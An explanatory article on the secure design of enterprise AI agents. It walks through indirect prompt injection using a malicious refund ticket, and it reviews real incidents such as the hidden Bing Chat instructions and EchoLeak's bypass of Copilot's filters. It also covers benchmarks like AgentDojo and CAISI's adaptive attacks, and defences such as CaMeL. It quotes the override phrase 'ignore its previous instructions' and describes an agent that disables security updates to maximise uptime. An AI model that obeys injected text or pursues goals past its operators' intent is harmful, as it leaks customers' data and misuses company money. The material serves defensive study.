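# Secure design of AI agents in enterprise software: lifecycle frameworks, risks and controls

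## How an AI agent acts inside a company's systems

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps toward a goal by calling tools. The model itself only produces text. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a database search, a payment service or a mail server, that turn the text into actions. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, handle purchasing and manage stock. An agent needs access to much the same mail, files and accounts as an employee doing that work. Secure design means letting agents do the work without leaking data, making wrong payments or destroying records, even when someone is trying to trick them.

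*Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from the model developer Anthropic, distinguishes agents from workflows by what controls the sequence of steps. Both use a language model, but programmers fix a workflow's sequence in code, while the model directs the sequence in an agent. As a result, nobody can predict from the code what an agent will do on a given day.

How much to entrust to an AI agent is disputed. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Businesses have already gone further. In *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, Shazal and Koen (2026) describe retailers, travel firms and telecoms providers that run shopping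 and sales agents in production.

### The agent loop

Everything the model works from sits in its context, one long sequence of text that the surrounding application assembles. At the start the context holds the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the task. Then a cycle begins, which Anthropic's *How tool use works* lays out for developers:

1. The application sends the context to the model.
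2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments (the refund tool, say, with an order number and an amount).
3. Other software, usually the company's own, runs the tool.
4. The application adds the result to the context and sends the whole conversation back.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call or the run stops for some other reason, such as a length limit.

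According to Anthropic's documentation, "the model never runs anything on its own." At step 3, the company's own code can therefore still check the amount, ask a person or refuse the request before it is executed. The exceptions are some tools, such as web search, that the model's vendor runs on its own servers. The company's application is usually informed of those calls afterwards.

Step 4 also matters because the application resends the accumulated conversation with each request, since the model keeps no memory between them. A sentence that entered the context in the second round is normally still there in the ninth.

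OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* sorts tools into data tools, which fetch information; action tools, which change or send something; and other agents that an agent can call. Connecting these tools once took custom code for every new data source. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 to address this. MCP is an open standard through which agents discover and call tools offered by servers. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that a developer puts data or functions behind an MCP server, and AI applications connect to it as clients. A call is a short message with the tool's name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported in a July 2026 release post that its main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

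The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a person picking one. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call but does not require it, although it does require certain metadata fields in every request.

Servers also need to identify the caller. The agent's software typically presents an access token, a string of characters that represents permission to do certain things. The server checks the token but not the reason for the request, and a thief with a copy of an ordinary token gets the same access.

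### One ticket from start to finish

An online shop might have a support agent with four tools: one reads tickets, one looks up customers, one issues refunds and one sends email. Agents like this are ordinary. Anthropic named customer support as one of two especially promising uses of agents, and included refunds and ticket updates among the actions. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her $40 back.

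| Step | Outsiders' text that enters | Company authority in use |
|---|---|---|
| The application loads the shop's instructions and tool descriptions | None, unless another firm wrote a tool's description | None yet |
| The agent reads the ticket | The customer's entire message | Access to the ticket system |
| The agent looks up the customer | Name, address and delivery notes, which customers typed themselves | Access to customer records |
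| The agent refunds $40 | Perhaps a message from the payment provider | Power to pay out the shop's money |
| The agent emails the customer | None, unless the mail server returns a message | The shop's name, and a route for data to leave |

The agent takes in outsiders' text wherever it reads. Even the shop's own customer records have fields that strangers filled in. Shazal and Koen observe that in commerce most of the context comes from other people, including sellers, reviewers and competitors, and they treat every read from the company's own backend as untrusted input. Yet every tool call uses the company's authority. No employee handled the refund, and the model took the order and the amount from what it had read.

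### The same run with a malicious ticket

Another ticket opens with a report of a cracked kettle, followed by a paragraph formatted like an internal notice about a change to the returns procedure. The notice instructs the agent to do three things before closing the ticket: look up the customer with a given address, email her order history to an "audit mailbox" that belongs to the attacker, and refund the attached order at $400.

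When the agent reads the ticket, the notice enters the context alongside the shop's real instructions. If the model follows the notice, its next three tool calls open a stranger's record, mail the record out, and pay the money. Each call is well formed and carries a valid token.

Security people call this indirect prompt injection. In a prompt injection, a model follows an attacker's text as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in data the agent reads, and direct when the attacker types it to the agent. OpenAI gives the example of a direct injection in which a user tells a support agent to ignore its previous instructions and send a $1000 refund.

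The agent has also become a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. The attacker had no access to the customer database and used the agent's instead. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe the same pattern in a procurement agent, where the fraud takes longer to spot because the audit log shows a trusted identity doing things it had permission to do. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests estimating the damage by imagining that the attacker has direct use of the agent's tools and taking the worst case.

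The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The choice of denominator matters because an attacker may get many attempts at one scenario.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, had agents summarise a web page that concealed a command to upload a file of secrets. In a test of 100 attacks, a plain command falsely attributed to the user succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model except the small open model gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. When the researchers added a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning and justified the upload, success rates rose to between 56% and 70%. The models date from 2025, but it will probably remain true that a model that resists crude attacks may still follow a better disguised one.

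### Why instructions and data mix

Programmers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language applications use to query databases. If an application builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL into the name field and get the database to execute it. A parameterised query prevents this. The application sends the command with an empty slot and sends the input separately, so the database engine treats the input as a value, however it is worded. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites.

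A language model has no separate slot for data. It receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. Developers put markers around the system's text, the user's text and the tools' output, and train models to rank one above another. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and no parser enforces the ranking, which the model has only learned to follow most of the time.

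*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap to the model's first layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a conventional model, the word "refund" gets the same embedding whether it appears in the shop's policy or in a stranger's ticket, so the model must use the surrounding text to distinguish the two.

Ye and colleagues measured how badly models can fail to separate roles. They wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which marker a passage carried. They then took messages people had written to chatbots and labelled them as tool output. Across four open models, the classifiers gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88% and "tool" no more than 20%, so the style of the text had more influence than its label. The researchers also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent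 leak a file, keeping the command fixed and varying only the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. The four models were moderate in size (20 to 120 billion parameters), so larger ones may separate roles better.

Zverev and colleagues designed a model that partly separates instructions from data. It splits the embedding of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, turning (a, b) into (−b, a). The same word therefore has a different embedding depending on its source. The application decides which tokens count as data, so an attacker cannot relabel them by clever phrasing. Averaged across the models tested, attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one collection of prompt injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

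They also measured utility, which for an agent is the share of legitimate tasks it completes, with and without a defence. Any claim about a defence needs both utility and attack success rate, because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. They estimated utility from how often the model carried out genuine instructions and how its answers compared with an older model's, and for most models the defence barely changed either measure. The defence is a real improvement, but it was tested on small models facing fixed attacks in a single exchange, and it doesn't reduce the attack success rate to zero, whereas a parameterised query does so for SQL injection.

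Changing the embeddings cannot remove a deeper obstacle. A support ticket nearly always contains a request, and the agent's job is to act on it, whereas a name field never legitimately contains a database command. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that agents have to pick up new instructions as they work, for example from a tool's documentation. A useful instruction differs from an attack in its source and scope. The kettle buyer's request concerns her own order, while the fake notice concerns someone else's record. To enforce that difference, a program has to know who sent the ticket and whose record is open, and it cannot safely learn either from the ticket's wording.

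David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection mostly has. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and wants designers to focus on system-level defences, meaning rules outside the model that limit what it can do, whatever it outputs.

### Four routes to the same bad refund

The shop can also lose the $400 for reasons quite different from a deceived agent, and a defence against one cause may do nothing to prevent the others.

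An agent's access can cause harm even when its model plays no part. An attacker who steals the agent's token can call the refund service directly, and training the model to resist injected text would not prevent this. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that such thefts happen when organisations leave keys and tokens unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Excessive access can also cause damage without any theft. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an update agent can write anywhere in the file system. When an insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both.

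The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its present task needs. A developer can list the permissions for an ordinary phone app once, but an agent's list changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent working in a project tracker. To comment on issue 745, it needs write access to one comment box. If it is then asked to summarise the issue, it should need only read access. For the shop, strict least privilege would let the agent refund only this customer's order, up to its price, until this ticket closes.

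Attackers can also reach an agent through the MCP servers, plugins and software libraries it depends on, which other people wrote. The agencies describe a support agent much like the shop's, to which the company has added a third-party scheduling component without a thorough review. An attacker takes over the component, exploits permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and moves across to the agents that handle billing and refunds. This can happen even if every ticket in the queue is harmless. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, therefore lists the supply-chain attacker separately from the malicious content provider. The content provider only has to write something the agent will read, while the supply-chain attacker has to get code into the system, such as a calculator plugin that waits for a particular prompt before it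 misuses the agent's privileges.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. The model may read $40.00 as $400, or confuse two customers who share a name. It may also pursue its goal in a way its designers would not want. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that switches off security updates because they cause reboots. A filter that screens for injected instructions would not catch these failures, but a cap on refunds would still limit the loss from a mistaken refund.

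### Building and testing software that varies

For ordinary software, companies manage such risks through a secure development lifecycle, which includes security work in every stage of a product's life. Designers identify possible attackers and decide what access each part needs. Developers review code and vet outside components, and testers attack the product before release. Operators monitor logs and install patches, then revoke credentials when the product is retired. ASD's ACSC and its partners organize their advice on agents into similar stages (design, develop, deploy, operate), and IBM's October 2025 agent development lifecycle adapts this approach to enterprise agents.

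Much of software testing relies on repeatability. A tester finds a bug and writes a test that reproduces it, a programmer fixes the bug, and the test passes from then on. But an agent can respond differently to the same input, because the model normally picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates. In production, small differences in the context or in the systems around the agent add to the variation.

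A single passed test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist an attack. Even if the shop runs its malicious ticket 100 times and the agent resists every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers can exploit a small failure rate by trying repeatedly. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a guard that correctly denies access 99% of the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

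Shazal and Koen recommend testing from snapshots. Since the model keeps no memory, a tester can construct any conversation state, even a long and contradictory one, then add one message and run the agent. They grade the outcome, mostly ignore the steps the agent took, and judge changes by the pass rate over several trials. They suggest 50 to 100 cases for each kind of user task, with equal numbers where the agent should comply and where it should refuse, so that an agent that refuses too often also fails. Even with these tests, they don't rely on the model to follow a rule about money, because a rule in the prompt is "one injection or one bad sample away from being skipped."

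## From the discovery of prompt injection to the first hijacked office assistants, 2022 to mid-2025

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks, but the attack still worked.

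In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), published the next day, the programmer Simon Willison proposed calling this "prompt injection". He took the name from SQL injection because developers were building GPT-3 applications by appending strangers' text to their own instructions. Willison's *Why AI systems might never be secure* (2025) quotes an Economist article that credits him "and others" with coining the term independently.

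The first attacks mostly caused embarrassment. That same month, a recruitment startup ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. Twitter users got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president if he didn't support remote work. In January 2024, the delivery firm DPD switched off a customer service bot after customers found that it would swear on command. In both cases, the attackers typed their instructions directly to the bot, which could only reply with text.

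Willison hoped for a fix like the parameterised query, with separate fields for instructions and data. OpenAI already had a model with two such fields, but injections in the data field still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time. Goodside suggested wrapping untrusted text in quotation marks, but another programmer soon found a way past them. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

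### Instructions planted where a model will read them

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can inject prompts without interacting with the model directly, and named the technique indirect prompt injection.

Their real-world target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers hid instructions in a part of the page that browsers don't display. In one test, Bing Chat got a user who was posing as a journalist to reveal a name, then offered a link with the name built into its address. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker. The hidden text only instructed the model to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and the model invented the other details, including a secret online community that the journalist could join. Bing Chat would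 end a conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to drop its safety rules), but it accepted the same kind of text from a web page.

The researchers also built mock assistants that closely resemble today's agents, with tools to read and send email, search an address book and save notes. A poisoned email got one assistant to forward the message to the user's contacts, whose own assistants could then do the same. Another assistant saved part of an injection to its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall their last conversation, when it read the note and was compromised again.

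Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but did not measure their success rates. Their mock tools returned prepared content, and an attack on a code-completion product was much less effective in larger programs. But their prompts often worked on the first try, even with spelling mistakes. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the new assistant for office mail and documents, so they couldn't test it for the same weakness.

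### Marking the untrusted text

The cheapest remedy was to tell the model which text not to obey. On its own this did almost nothing for GPT-3.5 Turbo in tests by a Microsoft team, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. They tried three ways of making the boundary more obvious:

- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the untrusted text.
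- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that a support ticket reads "My^kettle^arrived^cracked".
- Encoding converts the text into a format such as base64, which looks like a random string of letters and digits but which a capable model can read.

In each case the developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model to obey nothing inside it.

Without a defence, attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded on more than half the documents. Delimiters roughly halved that rate. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% when the model summarised documents and 8.0% when it answered questions about them, while encoding reduced it to 0% and 1.8%. Datamarking didn't lower the model's scores on ordinary language tasks. Encoding lowered them sharply because GPT-3.5 Turbo made decoding mistakes, though GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

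The test was easy, though. The team generated 1,000 documents, all variations on one attack, which told the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as a success only if the reply was the keyword alone. The model had no tools to misuse, and no attacker revised the text after it failed.

Hines and colleagues advised against delimiters, since an attacker who learns the symbols can type them to make text appear to be outside the marked section. For datamarking, they suggested a new random marker for every request. If the marker has k characters drawn from a set of N, an attacker guesses it with probability 1/Nᵏ, which for five characters from a set of 30 is about one in 24 million. This makes forgery unlikely, but a model can still follow instructions in correctly marked text. The team compared the problem to old telephone networks, which sent control tones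 down the same line as callers' voices. Engineers moved the tones to different frequencies, which stopped voices from triggering them by accident, but hobbyists learned to imitate the tones and made free long-distance calls. Phone companies only solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which language models don't have.

It's also unclear whether spotlighting works for the reason its inventors had in mind. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a version tested on emails, with a marker every eight characters, worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection. This suggests that the model hadn't learned to tell whose text it was reading.

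### Filters

A filter is a separate classifier or model that screens text for injected instructions. People proposed filters within days of the first attacks, and Willison (2022) soon objected in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*. If the filter is itself a language model, attackers can inject instructions into it too, and one early example told the detector to report that it had found no injection. Filters also block harmless text. Some early web forums deleted anything that looked like an HTML tag for security, which prevented users from discussing HTML. Similarly, an injection filter may block an article about injections.

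His main objection was that a 99% success rate isn't good enough in security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. He allowed that 95% might be enough for some applications, and that a person could approve the dangerous actions.

Greshake and colleagues also noted a dilemma in filtering out attacks. A simple filter that was never trained to follow instructions is hard to hijack, but it may miss an attack that is encoded or phrased indirectly. A filter capable of decoding such an attack may also follow the instructions in it.

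### Training the model to rank its instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to build the defence into the model. They ranked the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above tool outputs. A lower-ranking instruction can still be legitimate. For example, a developer's car sales bot should speak Spanish if a customer asks it to, but ignore or refuse an instruction to sell a car for $1.

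To make harmless training examples, the team took a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if the developer had sent the whole request. For harmful examples, they trained the model to answer as if it had never received the lower-ranking instruction. They also trained a second model to write injections for web search results, and rewarded it whenever an injection confused the first model.

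They applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its resistance to attack improved by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had kept out of the training, including injections in the output of tools other than the browser. Training worked much better than describing the hierarchy in the prompt. However, the trained model also refused some harmless requests, mainly ones the researchers had written to look like attacks.

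This was real progress, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that powerful attacks would probably still succeed. Companies also faced a more practical problem, because the team had kept things simple by treating every instruction in a web page or a tool's output as one to ignore. That suits a search assistant, but not a support agent that reads tickets through a tool and is supposed to act on the requests in them. Finer rankings have been slow to arrive. As late as June 2026, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduced a five-level version on the grounds that no published method went beyond three or four.

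### AgentDojo, a test with real tool calls

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attacker can get an agent to take actions such as moving money, rather than just print a keyword. It simulates four workplaces in which tool calls send messages, make bookings and reduce account balances. Each workplace has a set of ordinary user tasks and a set of attacker goals, and every task is paired with every goal.

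| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat and web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In a typical banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The attacker's instruction is placed in text that the agent has to read and that an outsider could plausibly control. The agent can then make any tool calls available to it. Afterwards, an ordinary program checks the simulated bank to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got any money. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

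AgentDojo reports three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs, each combining a user task with an attacker's goal, in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met, with one attempt per pair.

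Even without an attack, none of the 2024 agents completed as many as 66% of the tasks. The standard attack was a message claiming that another job had to be done first. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of pairs of user task and attacker goal when it addressed both the user and the model by the right name. A wrong guess at either name cut the rate by about half. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones were often not capable enough to complete the attacker's task. The rate also depended heavily on the setting. It was 92% in the Slack workplace, where attackers control much of what the tools return. The attack never achieved one travel goal, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details.

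Debenedetti and colleagues then tested defences on GPT-4o. A classifier that stopped the agent whenever it detected an injection raised so many false alarms that utility dropped significantly, much as Willison had predicted. Repeating the user's request after every tool result helped, but they doubted this would work against an attacker who told the model to ignore later instructions.

The most effective defence restricted the agent's tools instead of trying to recognise attacks. Before the agent read any outside text, the model picked the tools that the user's task required and lost access to the rest. An agent that had to summarise mail could then read mail but not send it. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%. The defence has two limits, both of which apply to a shop's refund agent. In 17% of the pairs of user task and attack, the tools for the task were also enough for the attack. Sometimes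 an agent also can't know which tools it needs until it has read something.

The researchers warned against treating their attacks as a fixed test, because it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one attack and little else. They designed AgentDojo so that others could add to it, and others have. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes more than 900 pairs, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used the same four workplaces to compare 13 models.

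### From 11% to 81%

The warning about fixed attacks proved right within months, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* showed in January 2025. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models. It tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the best performers on AgentDojo and much more resistant to the known attacks than its predecessor.

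CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the Workspace tasks and tested them on Workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Since the attackers hadn't used the test tasks during development, they can't simply have tailored their text to those tasks. The same attacks worked in the other three workplaces, which suggests that a real attacker wouldn't need to know much about the company.

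So the 11% had mostly measured how well the model handled attacks that were already well known, because AgentDojo's standard messages were public and much the same for every model. A model can learn to resist a familiar style of message and still be hijacked by an unfamiliar one.

CAISI also added attack goals that would harm a company more than a stray email: downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. It frequently got the agent to do each of these. It recommends reporting results for each goal, because an average gives a harmless email the same weight as the theft of a user's files.

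In the last experiment, CAISI took five attacker goals, from sending an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and attempted each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded (1 − 0.43²⁵ ≈ 1). The lower figure implies that some attacks failed repeatedly while others needed only a few tries. A company therefore has to test repeated attempts to measure its exposure to a persistent attacker, because it can't work this out from a single-attempt average.

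Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the 81% result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the method remains more relevant. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI and its British counterpart, later studied attacks from a large public contest. From October 2025, other researchers ran adaptive tests on the early remedies.

### What the first guidance said about an agent's authority

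The experiments pointed towards limiting what an agent can do, but official guidance in these years mentioned this only briefly. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with the US agency CISA and agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. In the design chapter, the agencies advise that if an AI component needs to trigger actions, such as changing files or sending output to other systems, the developer should apply "appropriate restrictions to the possible actions", with fail-safes outside the model if necessary. They also ask for least privilege, and for users to opt in to riskier capabilities.

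The agencies don't explain in that chapter how to decide which restrictions are appropriate. They also don't say whose permissions the component should use when it acts for a customer, which matters when a stranger submits a ticket requesting another customer's record. But the agencies were writing for every kind of machine learning, and few companies had agents in 2023.

The following year, NIST published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which extends the agency's existing advice on secure software to AI models. Booth and colleagues recognise that these systems blur the line between code and data, and that unsanitised text can lead to injection-style attacks. But they cover only building models and integrating them into other software, and explicitly exclude deployment and operation. A company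 could therefore follow this guidance in full and still give the finished agent an administrator's password.

The most useful early advice on limiting what an assistant is allowed to do came from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software flaws. Its 2023 *Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* ranked prompt injection first and "excessive agency" eighth. OWASP traced excessive agency to tools that can do more than the job requires, permissions that are too broad, and too much freedom to act without approval. In its example, an assistant that summarises mail uses a plugin that can also send mail, and a malicious message tricks it into sending spam. A plugin that could only read mail, an access token that only permitted reading, or a person who had to press "send" would each have helped.

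OWASP has since written separate lists for agents. The US government was slower, and in January 2026 it was still inviting the public to advise CAISI on how to secure agent systems (Federal Register, 2026).

### MCP and EchoLeak

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) arrived in late 2024, between the AgentDojo study and the CAISI test, and made it easier to give an agent excessive agency by accident. Previously, a developer chose a product's tools and could consider how they might interact. With MCP, a user can connect one company's mail server and another's file server without either company knowing about the combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack that needed only GitHub's official MCP server. An attacker could post a request in a public software project, and an agent that read it could then open the user's private projects and copy what it found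 into a public proposal for a code change.

In June 2025 researchers at the security startup Aim Security disclosed a flaw they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Greshake and colleagues had been unable to test two years earlier. The attacker only had to send an employee an email, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with the company's own documents and followed the email's instructions. This exposed anything Copilot could retrieve for that employee, including mail, Teams chats and files in OneDrive and SharePoint.

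Microsoft had put several safeguards in the way, and the researchers got past all of them:

- A filter screened text for injected instructions. The email read like ordinary advice to its human recipient, and the filter let it through.
- Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing a link.
- The browser would only load images from approved addresses. Some of those addresses belonged to Microsoft services that would fetch an outside page on request, so the stolen data could leave as part of an image's address.

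Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration like those of 2023, but its target was a finished product that held companies' real documents.

### The lethal trifecta

By mid-June 2025, Willison could list similar attacks on more than a dozen products, going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left.

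From this he drew a rule that anyone can apply without understanding language models. An agent is open to data theft if it combines three things, which he called the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data;
- exposure to text that an attacker might control;
- some way to send information out.

The last is easy to overlook because an agent can leak data by loading an image or offering the user a link. A mail tool alone can provide all three.

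The trifecta shifted attention from how an attack is worded to what the agent can access. An attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, so nobody can test a filter against all of them, and Willison considers the 95% detection rates that vendors advertise a failing grade. But an agent has a short list of tools, which a company can review before deploying it. The AgentDojo results support his view, since removing unneeded tools cut the attack success rate to 7.5% even though the model itself was no more resistant to injected instructions.

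The rule is hard to follow in practice. The online shop's support agent has all three ingredients, and it needs them to read tickets, look up customers and answer them. If the shop let the agent email only the person who opened the ticket, the fake notice could no longer make it send an order history to a separate "audit mailbox". But the attacker opened the ticket, so the attacker could ask for the history in the reply. The shop also has to limit the lookup tool to the verified sender's own record.

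Willison's trifecta also covers only data theft. The fraudulent $400 refund involves no private data and no leak, only untrusted text and a tool that pays out money. An agent that avoids the trifecta can still empty an account or delete a database.

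## Designs that limit what a deceived agent can do, 2025

Removing unneeded tools still leaves an agent with the ones it needs, such as the refund tool for the shop's agent. Several designs from 2025 assume that attackers will sometimes deceive the model, so they use ordinary software outside the model to decide which tool calls go through and what data those calls can carry.

### One model plans, another reads

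The designs build on Willison's April 2023 proposal, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which splits the assistant into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's instructions and can call tools, but never receives text from anyone else. The quarantined model processes outsiders' text and has no tools, because Willison assumed it could "go rogue at any moment".

Between them sits a controller, an ordinary program that runs the tools and stores the results under names. Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

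1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and tells the model only the name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2.

An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which has the tools. Willison allowed one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model only has to pick a category from a fixed list, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

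Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and its protection fails if one programming mistake passes outside text to the privileged model. The design also treats everything the user enters as trusted, including text copied from a stranger.

The two-model design had another flaw. It protects the choice of steps but not the values that pass between them. Willison learned of this two years later from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, and he goes through its example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and both the document's name and Bob's address are in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and anyone who can write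 in the notes can trick it into returning a different one. The privileged model then carries out exactly the steps it planned and sends the document to the attacker.

### CaMeL

The same paper introduced CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. It does this before anything has read outside text, so outsiders have no say in the steps.
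2. A custom interpreter runs the program. Where a step involves making sense of untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its tags, so an address extracted from an email is as untrusted as the email.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. A policy might always allow the agent to fetch mail, but let it send mail only to a trusted recipient. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user.

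Christodorescu and colleagues call this approach "solution as code". It helps security because the plan is a program, which engineers can analyse with standard methods before running it.

Suppose the shop tells a CaMeL agent to resolve ticket 812, refunding any item that arrived damaged. The privileged model might write:

```
ticket  = read_ticket(812)
damaged = ask_quarantined("Did an item arrive damaged?", ticket, yes_or_no)
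number  = ask_quarantined("What is the order number?", ticket, integer)
order   = look_up_order(number)
if damaged:
    refund(order, order.price)
    reply = ask_quarantined("Draft a reply", ticket, text)
    send_email(ticket.sender, reply)
```

Only the quarantined model now reads the three instructions in the malicious ticket's fake notice. The first was to look up a stranger by her address, but the program has no such step and the notice can't add one. The second was to send her order history to an "audit mailbox", but the program's only email goes to the ticket's sender. The third was to issue a $400 refund, but the amount comes from the shop's own order record.

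The attacker still controls the quarantined model's answers and could, for example, put a stranger's order number in the ticket. Because the number is tagged as coming from the ticket, a policy can require the order to belong to the ticket's sender, but someone at the shop has to think of that rule. The attacker can also lie about the damage, as any dishonest customer can, and collect the price of their own order. The reply is free text, so an injection could make it promise a $400 credit in the shop's name.

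*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally describes these limits. In a two-model agent with a fixed plan, an injection cannot add tool calls and can only make an answer wrong. Without tags, a wrong answer may be enough to leak data, because the quarantined model can copy confidential notes into a reply that the plan then sends. CaMeL-style tags can block that leak. But if the tags follow only data and ignore branches, an injection can still leak one bit of a secret. It can make an answer depend on the secret, and if that answer determines which branch the program takes, anyone who can see which branch ran learns the bit.

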